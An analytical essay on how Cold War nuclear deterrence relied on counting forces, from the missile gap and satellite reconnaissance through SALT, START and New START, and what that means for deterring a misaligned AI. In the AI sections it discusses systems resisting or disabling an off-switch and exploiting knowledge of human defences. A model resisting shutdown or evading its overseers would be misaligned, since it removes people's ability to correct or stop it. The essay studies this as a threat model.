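# Observable nuclear forces and hidden AI capabilities: what deterrence loses when strength cannot be measured

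## What deterrence requires each side to know

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make the act not worth its expected gain. The theory took its present form during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each came to hold enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. Neither could stop the other's missiles, but each could estimate their number, at first from satellites and later also with inspectors on the ground.

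Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to borrow from deterrence theory. If a future AI system had goals that conflicted with human ones, people might try to restrain it by threatening to shut it down or take away the computers it runs on, much as the two superpowers restrained each other with threats. But humans have to infer an AI system's abilities from tests, whereas they can observe missile silos directly. The system, meanwhile, may have read a great deal about how humans defend themselves.

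### What makes a threat work

The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett defined deterrence as "dissuasion by means of threat". Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018) treat that phrase as the foundation of the concept in *What Deters and Why*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Army. The party making such a threat needs the capability and the will to carry it out, and the opponent has to believe that it has both. US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara insisted on this belief in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), saying that a potential aggressor must believe that the American power to retaliate is real and that the will to use it will not waver. Missiles the Soviets did not know about would not have deterred them, and McNamara went on to list the American forces in public: 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers below ground, 41 Polaris submarines carrying 656 more, and about 600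 long-range bombers.

The belief that deters an enemy can also be false. Arms Control Wonk's *The Psychology of Deterrence* (2014) quotes Henry Kissinger's observation that a bluff taken seriously deters better than a genuine threat taken for a bluff. Officials did not like to put it that way. A Cold War statement in an archive from the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) declares that deterrence cannot be bluff, and a few lines later calls it "the set of beliefs in the minds of the Soviet leaders". Because a bluff deters until someone challenges it, these remarks can both be right.

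A line of arithmetic helps to keep the parts straight. Suppose the opponent expects a gain *G* from the act, compared with not acting. It expects a cost *C* if the other side carries out its threat, and it puts the probability of that at *p*. Deterrence holds when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

Every quantity here is the opponent's own estimate. The threatening side can raise *C* by building weapons and *p* by showing resolve, but it has to guess at *G*. *G* can be large even when the opponent expects little from acting, because not acting may look worse. Mazarr and colleagues give the example of Soviet leaders in 1979, who were so afraid of losing a client state that they played down the risks of invading Afghanistan.

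Defences work on the other side of the same inequality, lowering *G* by making the act likely to fail. Theorists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. In its pure form it is hard to tell apart from ordinary defence, so it is simplest to count it as defence.

### Striking second

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an opponent's first attack. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that deterring a nuclear attack requires this capability, and that owning bombs is not enough to provide it. He disputed a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers could hold off an enemy with ten thousand missiles, because the enemy would fire at the bombers first. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate points, in shelters able to withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, he put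 a bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million. A retaliatory force must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Most of these requirements depend on what the enemy can do, so a defender has to judge the enemy's capabilities correctly to judge his own deterrent.

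Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each side could destroy the other's society with a second strike. McNamara estimated that 400 of the 2,200 weapons on the American alert force, each averaging more than a megaton, would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. A university course page, *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, dates the mutual condition from 1968, after periods of American monopoly and superiority. Defences become dangerous under this condition, because a side that can shoot down the retaliation no longer has to fear it. McNamara tried to explain this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at their June 1967 summit; the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". That September, McNamara told Americans that a heavy missile defence would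 only push the Soviets to build enough new offensive weapons to cancel it (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

### What an opponent can hide

How closely one party can fit a threat to another depends on observability, meaning how well it can estimate the other's strength, with a known margin of error and without having to trust the other's word. For example, a table of Soviet forces in McNamara's *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson on the 1968 budget puts the number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers in 1966 at 310 to 364, or about 8 per cent either side of the midpoint. The projection for 1971 is 660 to 1,000, or about 20 per cent either side.

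Those margins could be wrong. An earlier intelligence estimate had put the 1968 figure at 514 to 582. When the Soviets then sped up their deployment of one type of missile, McNamara could see the change and correct for it, raising his own estimate to between 600 and 700, entirely above the old range. He also expected warning of new technology. The United States might not detect a Soviet programme to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile until about three years before it mattered, but that would leave enough time to respond.

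Observability can apply to a single event as well as a stockpile. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan, British and American weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up the radioactive debris. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point calls the ability to detect such an event "threshold observability", and argues that any instrument is unlikely to do the same for the first AI that surpasses humans in every field. The essay is about governments watching one another's AI programmes. When humans measure an AI system they face directly, the system itself may also have an interest in the result.

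An opponent may hide its capability, which is what it is able to do. It may hide its resolve, which is how much cost it would bear to get its way, or how ready it is to carry out its own threats. Or it may hide its intention, which is what it plans to do. A satellite photograph bears mainly on capability. The political scientist James Fearon, as the online essay *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* summarises him, named private information about capabilities and resolve, together with the incentive to misrepresent them, as one of the two main reasons that rational states fight. (The other is that they cannot commit themselves to a settlement.)

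Cold War planners managed without knowing much about the other side's intentions. In his 1967 speech McNamara asked whether the Soviet Union was trying to acquire the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike. He thought not, but admitted that he could not be certain. He called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would prepare for a "worst plausible case" whatever the Soviets intended. In his memorandum, that case was 150 large SS-9 missiles with six accurate warheads each by 1973, alongside an extensive missile defence. He could set intentions aside only because he could put an upper limit on Soviet capability, judging anything more extreme too unlikely to need action given the state of Soviet technology and the expense.

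How much an aggressor's motivation matters probably depends on the size of the threat. Mazarr and colleagues examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter attacks on other countries, and concluded that the aggressor's motivation comes first and is in some ways decisive. Weakly motivated aggressors are easy to deter, but intensely motivated ones can be impossible to deter. McNamara was threatening to end Soviet society, and few motives outweigh that. A promise to fight for a distant ally is a smaller and more doubtful threat, so it matters much more how badly the aggressor wants to attack.

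Hidden intentions also make it harder for a defender to know when to make threats. Mazarr and colleagues distinguish general deterrence, the ongoing effort to discourage attacks, from immediate deterrence, the effort to stop a specific, imminent attack. Immediate deterrence requires new and more urgent threats, which a defender cannot make if it doesn't know an attack is imminent.

### An AI system as the party to be deterred

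In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the theory of war to humans and AI and argues, among other things, that conflict is more likely because AI is hard to measure. He considers AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones and that reason strategically, predicting what others will do and planning accordingly. These systems also have roughly human-level power, meaning they can replace human workers across much of the economy and could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks, or chemical and biological terrorism.

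Goldstein gives two main reasons to expect AI systems' goals to conflict with those of humans. First, a system learns its goals in training instead of having developers write them in, and the training rewards may not match what the developers wanted. Second, almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, which humans also want. The problem of deterring such a system arises only if someone builds one.

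An AI opponent offers few of the targets familiar to nuclear strategists. Goldstein points out that it may have no cities, territory or civilians to hold hostage, and biological weapons may not harm it. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, so attacking them would kill people. Goldstein also allows that the opponent could be a swarm of identical copies or a coalition of different systems. Threatening to switch off one copy may have little effect if the others carry on with the same plan.

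That leaves shutdown and the loss of compute, the processing power the system runs on. Both would matter to a system with goals, because it cannot pursue them while it is off. Goldstein argues that such a system might therefore resist having an off-switch at all, and that an agreement to accept one would shift power towards humans. Like Wohlstetter's bombers on the ground, an off-switch is a real capability to inflict harm, but it deters little if the system can disable it before acting.

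Goldstein restricts his analysis to a wide middle range of AI power. Systems much weaker than humans pose little risk, whatever their goals. Systems vastly stronger than humans also fall outside the theory, and he compares them to people who step on ant-hills. The ants can impose no cost worth considering, so *C* in the inequality above is zero and their threats do not affect the decision, however resolved they are. One commenter on the online version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that ants living among people have more urgent problems than how to bargain with them.

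The commenter has a point if one expects AI to pass quickly through the middle range. Restricting the discussion to that range is still right, because deterrence doesn't apply outside it. But to know whether deterrence applies to a given system, humans must know roughly how strong the system is, and they may be unable to measure that.

### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that deterrence would work badly against an AI system runs as follows.

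1. Nuclear deterrence was steadier because each side could count the other's forces.
2. Humans cannot measure AI capabilities comparably well.
3. An AI system can draw up an inventory of human defences.
4. Only a party that knows what it must deter can set a threat correctly.
5. Human threats against an AI system would therefore be set wrongly, in ways that nuclear threats were not.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about setting threats, and the inequality shows why someone might believe that claim. An AI system's strength affects both sides of the inequality. A stronger system is more likely to succeed at whatever it attempts, which raises *G*, and more likely to escape punishment, which lowers *p* × *C*. Humans who underestimate the system's strength will think their threat is sufficient when it is not. Humans also have to know what the system cares about. Mazarr and colleagues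 quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who held that exploiting a power to hurt requires knowing "what an adversary treasures and what scares him".

A threat can also be too harsh to work. In the cases Mazarr and colleagues studied, leaving an adversary no way out was a poor method of deterring it. Similarly, the threat of shutdown gives an AI system no reason to hold back if it expects humans to shut it down whatever it does.

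It matters whether an AI system knows the inventory of human defences. If neither side knew the other's strength, both might be cautious, but a system that knew the defences would have an advantage. Wohlstetter described this advantage in 1958, when a secretive Soviet Union faced an open democracy. The attacker can study the defender's weaknesses at every hurdle and choose the time and circumstances that suit him. "It is important not to confuse our uncertainty with his", he wrote, since American ignorance of the number and accuracy of Soviet missiles would not deter the Soviets.

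The comparison with AI requires only that nuclear estimates gave planners a range they could plan against and revise, which is all "comparably well" means in the argument. McNamara's estimates were inexact, but they gave him such a range. The historical claim requires that the superpowers' counting of each other's missiles itself added some stability, beyond what the destructiveness of the weapons and the submarines that nobody could find would have provided anyway.

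## How the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's forces

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies knew that the Soviet Union had tested intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), but they did not know how many it had ready to fire. Many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. The agencies gave their best guesses in National Intelligence Estimates, secret joint papers where any agency could dissent in a footnote.

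In February 1960 the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* forecast 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, and 350 to 450 by mid-1963. The analysts worked out how many missiles Soviet planners would need to destroy American bomber bases and missile sites, then judged how far the Soviets would go towards that goal, given the unhurried pace of their test firings. They did not base the forecast on a count of missiles. Air Force intelligence thought the Soviets were after "decisive military superiority" and forecast 640 launchers by mid-1963.

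The analysts re-examined the evidence that summer. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, which the Board approved in August 1960, they admitted that they could not positively identify any operational launching site away from the test range. They described three possible Soviet programmes, leading to 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and the Navy thought the smallest most likely, the Director of Central Intelligence the middle one, and the Air Force the largest. The Army's intelligence chief added an objection that has held up well. He argued that much of the evidence was negative, and that his colleagues were overestimating because they habitually set it aside as insufficient.

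The first successful CORONA photographic satellite flew that same month, but the agencies took another year to correct their estimates. In June 1961 the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, but acknowledged that the agencies still could not confirm the location of any outside the test range. The analysts said they relied on their "sense of the tempo of the program" and on a judgement about how much they had probably missed. Three months later, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the figure to 10 to 25.

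The table gives the main estimates and dissents. The mid-1961 figures in the August 1960 row come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an internal memorandum written in May 1961.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Other views for 1961 | Launchers by mid-1963 | Air Force view for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Air Force 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
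| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | Army and Navy 50; Air Force 200 | 400 (CIA) | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | Army and Navy "a few"; Air Force at least 120 | 150–300 | about 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Air Force about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |

The midpoint of the first forecast for 1961 was nearly ten times the midpoint of the last. The June range was wide but did not extend low enough to include the September range. The agencies had always stated a margin of error, but they based it on their own reasoning about Soviet motives, so it did not show how wrong they might be.

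By September the analysts had a different basis for the margin. They reckoned they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where the Soviets were most likely to deploy ICBMs. They had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes, two of them in places they had never suspected, and had ruled out many suspected sites. The analysts knew what to look for because sites in the field closely resembled the installations at the test range. They set the upper figure of 25 to allow for complexes they had not yet found. Government censors still withhold the lines that identify the new sources. Satellite photographs were probably the most important, but John Gresham, in a popular account for the Warfare History Network, writes that the agencies also drew on the spy Oleg Penkovsky.

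Soviet leaders had encouraged the mistake. The analysts observed in June that Moscow had begun to exploit its ICBMs politically before it had any in service, and in September that Soviet propaganda had created an image of great ICBM strength. This was a bluff of the kind Kissinger described, and it worked until the Americans could check the Soviet claims.

The inflated estimates affected American planning in two ways. The more urgent was that they exaggerated the threat to Strategic Air Command's bombers, which Wohlstetter had worried about in 1958. In June 1961 the intelligence agencies thought the Soviets might already be able to attack every operational bomber base with missiles alone. By September they considered Soviet ICBMs "only a limited threat" to American nuclear forces, although the Air Force still called the threat serious.

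The second effect was on the size of the American missile force. According to Gresham, McNamara wanted to match the new force to the Soviet one but had to rely on inflated figures, while the head of Strategic Air Command pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times the number the United States eventually built. In his 1967 speech, McNamara said that the United States had expanded its forces as insurance against a Soviet build-up that was then only a possibility, and that with better information about Soviet plans it would not have needed such a large arsenal.

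McNamara was talking about Soviet plans. The United States went on adding missiles until 1967, six years after the agencies had corrected their count, so the missile gap cannot fully explain the buildup. Photographs showed the Americans how many launchers the Soviets had, but they still had to guess how many the Soviets would build. Later in the 1960s they guessed too low. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, an agency history, blames analysts for not recognising how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the American missiles.

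### Photographs and test signals

The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes how CORONA, a search satellite, photographed huge areas on film and sent the film back to Earth in a capsule. The early satellites stayed in orbit for about a day, and several more days could pass before interpreters in Washington saw the pictures. These showed buildings, submarines, aircraft and tanks, but little technical detail. From 1963 a second satellite, GAMBIT, took close photographs of a small number of the places CORONA had found. Analysts could use these close photographs to calculate a missile's range or a bomber's load.

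Because they had searched widely, the analysts could also conclude what was not there. In a 1968 intelligence report, they concluded that the Soviets had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year, because they believed CORONA would have photographed any that existed. In 1960 the Army's intelligence chief had wanted to draw a similar conclusion from a lack of evidence, but the agencies had not yet searched thoroughly enough to persuade his colleagues.

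Photographs of a closed silo reveal little about the missile inside, so the Americans also watched test flights. During a test, a missile radios measurements, called telemetry, to its engineers. American ground stations around the Soviet border, along with ships and aircraft near the flight paths, intercepted these signals. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman explain in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979) that data on fuel flow, for example, helped analysts calculate a missile's range and the weight it could carry. Radars also tracked the flights, and analysts could recognize a new type of missile because each type had its own radar signature.

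Soviet planners had an easier task because they could read American newspapers and congressional testimony as well as use their own reconnaissance satellites. In its 1960 forecast, the United States Intelligence Board assumed that Soviet planners could estimate future American forces "with fair accuracy" from open sources.

### The rules of 1972

From 1946 to 1970 the United States insisted that any arms agreement allow some on-site inspection. The Soviet Union usually replied that inspection was an excuse for spying. The historian Robert Perry traces the argument in *The Faces of Verification* (1977), a RAND paper. As late as 1960, Soviet spokesmen were also calling satellite reconnaissance unlawful. By 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was suggesting to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could replace inspectors in monitoring a nuclear test ban. Some American officials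 had concluded by 1965 that they could check limits on missile launchers without sending inspectors to the Soviet Union, and by mid-1968 their government privately agreed.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers. Both contained the same three rules on verification:

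- Each side would check the other's compliance by "national technical means", the treaty phrase for its own monitoring systems, chiefly satellites.
- Neither side would interfere with the other's means.
- Neither would use deliberate concealment to impede verification, although each could continue its existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could presumably keep the roof.

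The non-interference rule protected satellites that both governments refused to discuss in public. During the talks, the Americans noted that Soviet negotiators wanted to protect their own satellites, which helps explain why the Soviets accepted the rule. In 1969 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, had proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite system for checking arms agreements, but The Space Review reports that the US government did not take up the idea. According to Perry, the secrecy also made it harder to confront the other side with a violation, because a government had to reveal what it had seen and might give away how it had seen it.

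Under the Interim Agreement, neither side could build more ICBM silos, but either could replace older launchers with submarine launchers. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department history, gives the American totals as 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched missiles. The Soviet Union had around 1,500 ICBMs and had been adding about 200 a year. In October 1972, US intelligence put the Soviet totals at 1,527 ICBM launchers and 516 submarine launchers. The United States accepted fewer missiles partly because it led in long-range bombers and warheads.

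### How good the count had to be

Silos were suited to counting by satellite because they are large, take a long time to build and don't move. Only a few yards built submarines, so analysts could watch those yards by satellite and count the boats as they came out. Long-range bombers need long runways and spend most of their time parked in the open. Mobile weapons were harder to count. When American officials estimated the cost of monitoring a possible treaty, their worst case included photographing built-up areas twice every six months to look for missile interceptors on vehicles. Together with extra coverage of naval weapons, that would have meant launching six of each main type of photographic satellite a year instead of four, at an additional cost of $144 million.

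Milburn and Watman, who wrote the Mershon Center paper in support of a second treaty, SALT II, gave a numerical argument for why secret deployment would fail. A new weapon passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment. Suppose that American intelligence had no hope of noticing the research and only an even chance of noticing each of the other four stages. The probability that the Soviets could conceal all four would be

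0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6 per cent. The two authors thought that the real odds of detection were much better than even. But the multiplication is valid only if success in hiding one stage does not make it easier to hide the next, and a state that had learned to disguise a missile factory would probably be good at disguising the trains that left it. If all four stages escaped or failed together, the chance of success would be 50 per cent. The true figure must lie somewhere between, and the argument gives no way of telling where.

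Perry was less confident. He thought a state could conceal most of the steps in developing and producing a weapon, except operational testing and training near the end. He also doubted that late discovery would do much good, because a state caught after developing and partly deploying the weapon might be no worse off than if nobody had noticed.

This disagreement explains why officials spoke of "adequate" rather than perfect verification. Milburn and Watman considered verification adequate when the chance of timely discovery was "high enough to deter a significant violation", meaning one that could change the strategic balance. Suspicion justified asking the Soviets for an explanation, and an evasive answer was itself informative, so the Americans did not need proof that would satisfy a court.

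Adequate verification is therefore a form of deterrence, and the inequality *p* × *C* > *G* also applies to it, where *p* is the chance of discovery. Perry wrote that evasion becomes attractive if the rewards are large, the chance of being caught is slight and the penalty is small. American policy assumed that the Soviets would not try to cheat as long as they believed American satellites would catch them in time.

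Larger arsenals made the standard easier to meet. In 1961 an error of 25 launchers could have hidden the entire Soviet ICBM force. In 1972 the same error was less than 2 per cent of the force, far too small to help the Soviets disarm the United States. Some of the people who operated the satellites still thought the negotiators expected too much. The Space Review quotes an officer who wanted their representative on the negotiating team to "temper the optimism" about what the systems could do.

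### Counting warheads that nobody could see

By the time of SALT I, a count of launchers no longer gave the number of warheads. The United States was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile deliver several warheads to separate targets. Satellite photographs could not show how many warheads a missile in a silo carried.

American officials had considered banning MIRV tests before the talks opened in 1969. One proposal was to prohibit missiles from releasing several objects in space, but American spy satellites did this too. CORONA and GAMBIT each carried two film capsules by then, and the planned HEXAGON satellite would carry four. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, went through everything an observer could measure: the time and place of release, the object's weight, its propulsion,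 and how quickly the atmosphere slowed it.

That last property seemed the most promising. Film capsules slow down high in the atmosphere, whereas warheads usually pass through it with little braking. But a state could test warheads with almost any amount of drag or weight. Allen concluded that no measurable feature distinguished capsules from warheads well enough for a precise and verifiable ban. His office had an interest in this conclusion, since a carelessly worded ban would have prohibited its own satellites, but nobody seems to have found a better definition. A colleague, Captain John Meceda, objected that a ban would stop only the Americans, because Congress would not pay for secret tests.

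Ten years later the negotiators of SALT II got around the problem with a counting rule. President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty in June 1979, though the United States never ratified it. Under the rule, once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if it carried only one. The other side could observe these tests. The final stage of a MIRVed missile, called the bus, manoeuvres between releases, and analysts could infer the number of warheads from its movements as well as by radar.

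To see what the rule achieves, suppose a country has 300 silos for one type of missile. The missiles in 200 of them carry one warhead each and those in the other 100 carry three, for a true total of 500 warheads. The other side can photograph the 300 silos and has watched a missile of this type release three warheads in a test. From that evidence, the total could be anywhere from 300 to 900.

Under the SALT II rule, all 300 launchers count towards the limit on MIRVed missiles. The later START I treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. At three warheads per missile, this type would count as 900. That is 400 too many, but both sides can reach the same figure from what they can see, and they have nothing further to argue about. The owner also gains nothing under the treaty by secretly adding two warheads to each of the 200 single-warhead missiles, since they already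 count as carrying three. It could cheat by loading more warheads than it had ever tested, but its commanders would then be relying on a missile that had never flown in that form. (Laws that single out AI models by the compute used to train them make a similar substitution.)

The rule covered only numbers, so it could not settle disputes over quality, such as whether the Soviet Backfire bomber had the range to reach the United States.

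### Inspectors and declarations

START I, signed in 1991, was in force until 2009. It added on-site inspections to national technical means, and each side also had to give the other detailed data on its forces and notify it of changes. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, continued all three practices. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) sets out its main limits:

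| What New START counted | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles and bombers | 1,550 |
| Deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers | 700 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers | 800 |

Under New START, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Twice a year the two governments exchanged figures on their missiles, launchers and bombers and where they were based, and they sent notifications between exchanges when something moved or changed status. Inspectors therefore had declared figures to check. Because they could choose a missile and look, the treaty counted the warheads each missile actually carried instead of assigning a fixed number to every missile of a type. Each bomber, however, counted as one warhead no matter how many weapons it could carry.

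Inspecting a small random sample of missiles can discourage widespread cheating. Suppose that one missile in ten carries more warheads than its owner has declared, and that inspectors check ten randomly chosen missiles a year. Their chance of finding at least one violation in the first year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. After three years it is about 96 per cent. A state that cheated on only one missile in a hundred would face only a 26 per cent risk of discovery over the same three years, but it would also gain very little. Verification of this kind would be adequate by the standard that Milburn and Watman proposed.

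### After New START

The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Moscow promised to keep to the numerical limits, and in September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty ended. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* reports that Donald Trump ignored the offer because he wanted a new treaty that included China.

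New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Negotiators from the two countries met in Abu Dhabi that week and, according to the Kremlin, agreed that they should start new talks quickly. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

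Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three governments were discussing a joint commitment to restrict the use of AI in nuclear arsenals. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) describes a more modest result. The leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same vow about nuclear war 41 years earlier, as Croucher (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters that it might become a starting point, but that he saw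 no grounds for expecting formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three powers (RIA Novosti, *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026).

The United States and Russia still have satellites, radars and listening posts, which never depended on a treaty. CORONA satellites were photographing the Soviet Union twelve years before SALT I. When New START lapsed, so did each side's promise not to interfere with these systems or hide weapons from them, along with the declarations, the notifications and the right to inspect.

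China's arsenal gives some idea of what monitoring can do without those promises. China has never accepted limits or inspections, yet in February 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said its arsenal had grown since 2020 from the low 200s to more than 600 warheads, and that he expected more than 1,000 by 2030. The same week, an American official accused China of secret nuclear tests, which China denied. The two governments have no agreed procedure for settling the dispute.

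The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers, but they can no longer check how many warheads each missile carries. Both have missiles that can carry more warheads than they did under New START, so either country could add warheads without changing its number of launchers.

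## Which nuclear secrets made deterrence safer and which made it weaker

Soviet leaders kept most military matters secret, but they paraded their missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and left their missile and submarine bases visible to satellites. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) explain in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that most weapons become less useful once an enemy knows about them and can prepare a defence, but nuclear missiles lose little, because the enemy still cannot stop every one and a single missile can destroy a capital city. Both superpowers could therefore display their strength, and both expected the same disastrous result from a war. Gartzke and Lindsay think this openness contributed at least as much to deterrence as the weapons' destructiveness did.

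If they are right, the first premise of the argument about AI holds. But the superpowers also kept secrets about their nuclear forces, and at least one of those secrets made deterrence work better.

### Hidden submarines

A government can hide the number, current location or quality of its missiles, submarines and bombers. Quality means what the weapons can do, such as how close a missile lands to its target or how quietly a submarine moves.

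Missile submarines make deterrence more stable because the enemy knows their number but not their location. American analysts counted Soviet submarines as they left the shipyards, and McNamara announced the American total of 41. Neither government announced where its submarines patrolled.

Suppose 20 submarines are at sea and an attacker has an even chance of finding and sinking each one before it can fire. The chance of sinking all 20 is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Even with a 90 per cent chance against each submarine, the attacker would sink them all only about 12 per cent of the time. A single surviving Polaris submarine would have carried 16 missiles.

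Complete openness about nuclear forces would have been dangerous. If each side had known where all the other's submarines were, it could have aimed at all of them at once. Neither could then have counted on retaliating after a surprise attack, and in a crisis each government would have had to consider firing its missiles before it lost them.

The calculation assumes that finding one submarine does not make it easier to find the next. A breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet, and something close to this happened in the 1960s. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) reports that the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their boats quieter. Then a spy ring told the Soviets, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability. Until the spies reported, Soviet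 leaders may well have thought their submarines were safer than they were.

Hiding a submarine's position made deterrence safer because it protected the owner's ability to retaliate, but hiding a method of finding submarines made deterrence weaker because it threatened the other side's ability to do so. The essay from the Modern War Institute considers whether advanced AI could find submarines from faint traces such as wakes and small changes in water temperature. It predicts that navies will respond with decoys, including underwater drones that imitate a submarine.

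### What the treaties did not protect

Quality can matter more than number. Engineers describe a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half of its warheads land. Call this radius *r*, and suppose that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within a distance *d*. If the misses scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, one warhead's chance of destroying the silo is

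1 − 0.5ᵏ, where *k* = (*d*/*r*)².

The table shows what happens if *d* is 300 metres and an attacker fires one reliable warhead at each of 1,000 silos.

| Radius within which half the warheads land | Chance of destroying one silo | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 metres | 16% | about 840 |
| 300 metres | 50% | 500 |
| 150 metres | 94% | about 60 |

The attacker has the same number of missiles in every row, and satellite photographs of its silos would look the same.

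In 1976, RAND analyst William R. Harris wrote *Breakout Part I*, a top-secret draft for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that the government released in June 2025. The draft quotes the agency's view that limits on quality are usually harder to verify than limits on quantity. For example, it was easier to count complexes of missile interceptors than to tell whether the Soviets had improved their air defences enough to shoot down missiles. Harris thought this tempted negotiators to limit what they could check, even when other things mattered more.

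The 1972 rules against concealment and interference covered only the evidence that each side needed to check compliance. Harris concluded that the law tended to protect indicators that were easier to see and "often less important". His examples of what it left out were breakthroughs in missile defence, the effectiveness of anti-submarine warfare, the accuracy and manoeuvrability of warheads, and the range of weapons that the treaty limits did not cover. Several of these directly affect second-strike capability, because accurate warheads can destroy silos, anti-submarine warfare can destroy submarines, and missile defence can intercept the missiles that surviving forces launch.

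Harris writes that the Soviet Union set up a nationwide system between 1969 and 1971 to control radio emissions and hide activities from observation. It was running by May 1972, early enough for SALT I to allow it as an existing practice. The Soviets could also learn from the American press and intercepted communications which of their concealment efforts had worked.

American analysts had no comparable way to check themselves. Harris quotes Amrom Katz, a reconnaissance expert, who observed that analysts had, by definition, never found anything the Soviets had successfully concealed. Katz worried that finding so much else had made them smug. In Harris's view, the concealment they had detected set only a lower limit on what the Soviets could hide.

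He was unsure how far the true figure exceeded that limit. If certain Soviet defectors were genuine, the main Soviet deception organisation was small and not especially capable. If Moscow had sent them, the Americans might be misreading even good photographs, because analysts relied partly on human sources to interpret satellite data. His draft had not gone through RAND's usual review, so its account of Soviet concealment is best read as an informed suspicion.

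In a companion report, *Breakout Warning*, Perry (1977) considered how such concealment might end in breakout, a rapid move beyond agreed or expected limits before the other side can respond. Perry estimated that a new ICBM took four to eight years to develop and deploy, which gave the Americans time to notice. Cruise missiles and mobile missiles would probably take less time and much less construction. Photo interpreters could still recognise an ICBM but could no longer be sure of identifying a strategic bomber from photographs alone.

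The openness that Gartzke and Lindsay describe was therefore mostly about the number of weapons. Deterrence survived even though each superpower remained partly ignorant of the quality of the other's weapons, probably because no single improvement threatened silos, bombers and submarines all at once. Gartzke and Lindsay credit a variety of launch platforms with making war less likely. The count was useful because a hidden improvement in quality could not easily neutralize all the weapons counted.

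### When showing a weapon ruins it

A government with a new military advantage can reveal it now to frighten an enemy or keep it secret for use in a war. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), argue that states are more likely to reveal an advantage if they could replace it and the enemy might fail to counter it. They are more likely to hide one that they could not replace and that the enemy could easily defeat.

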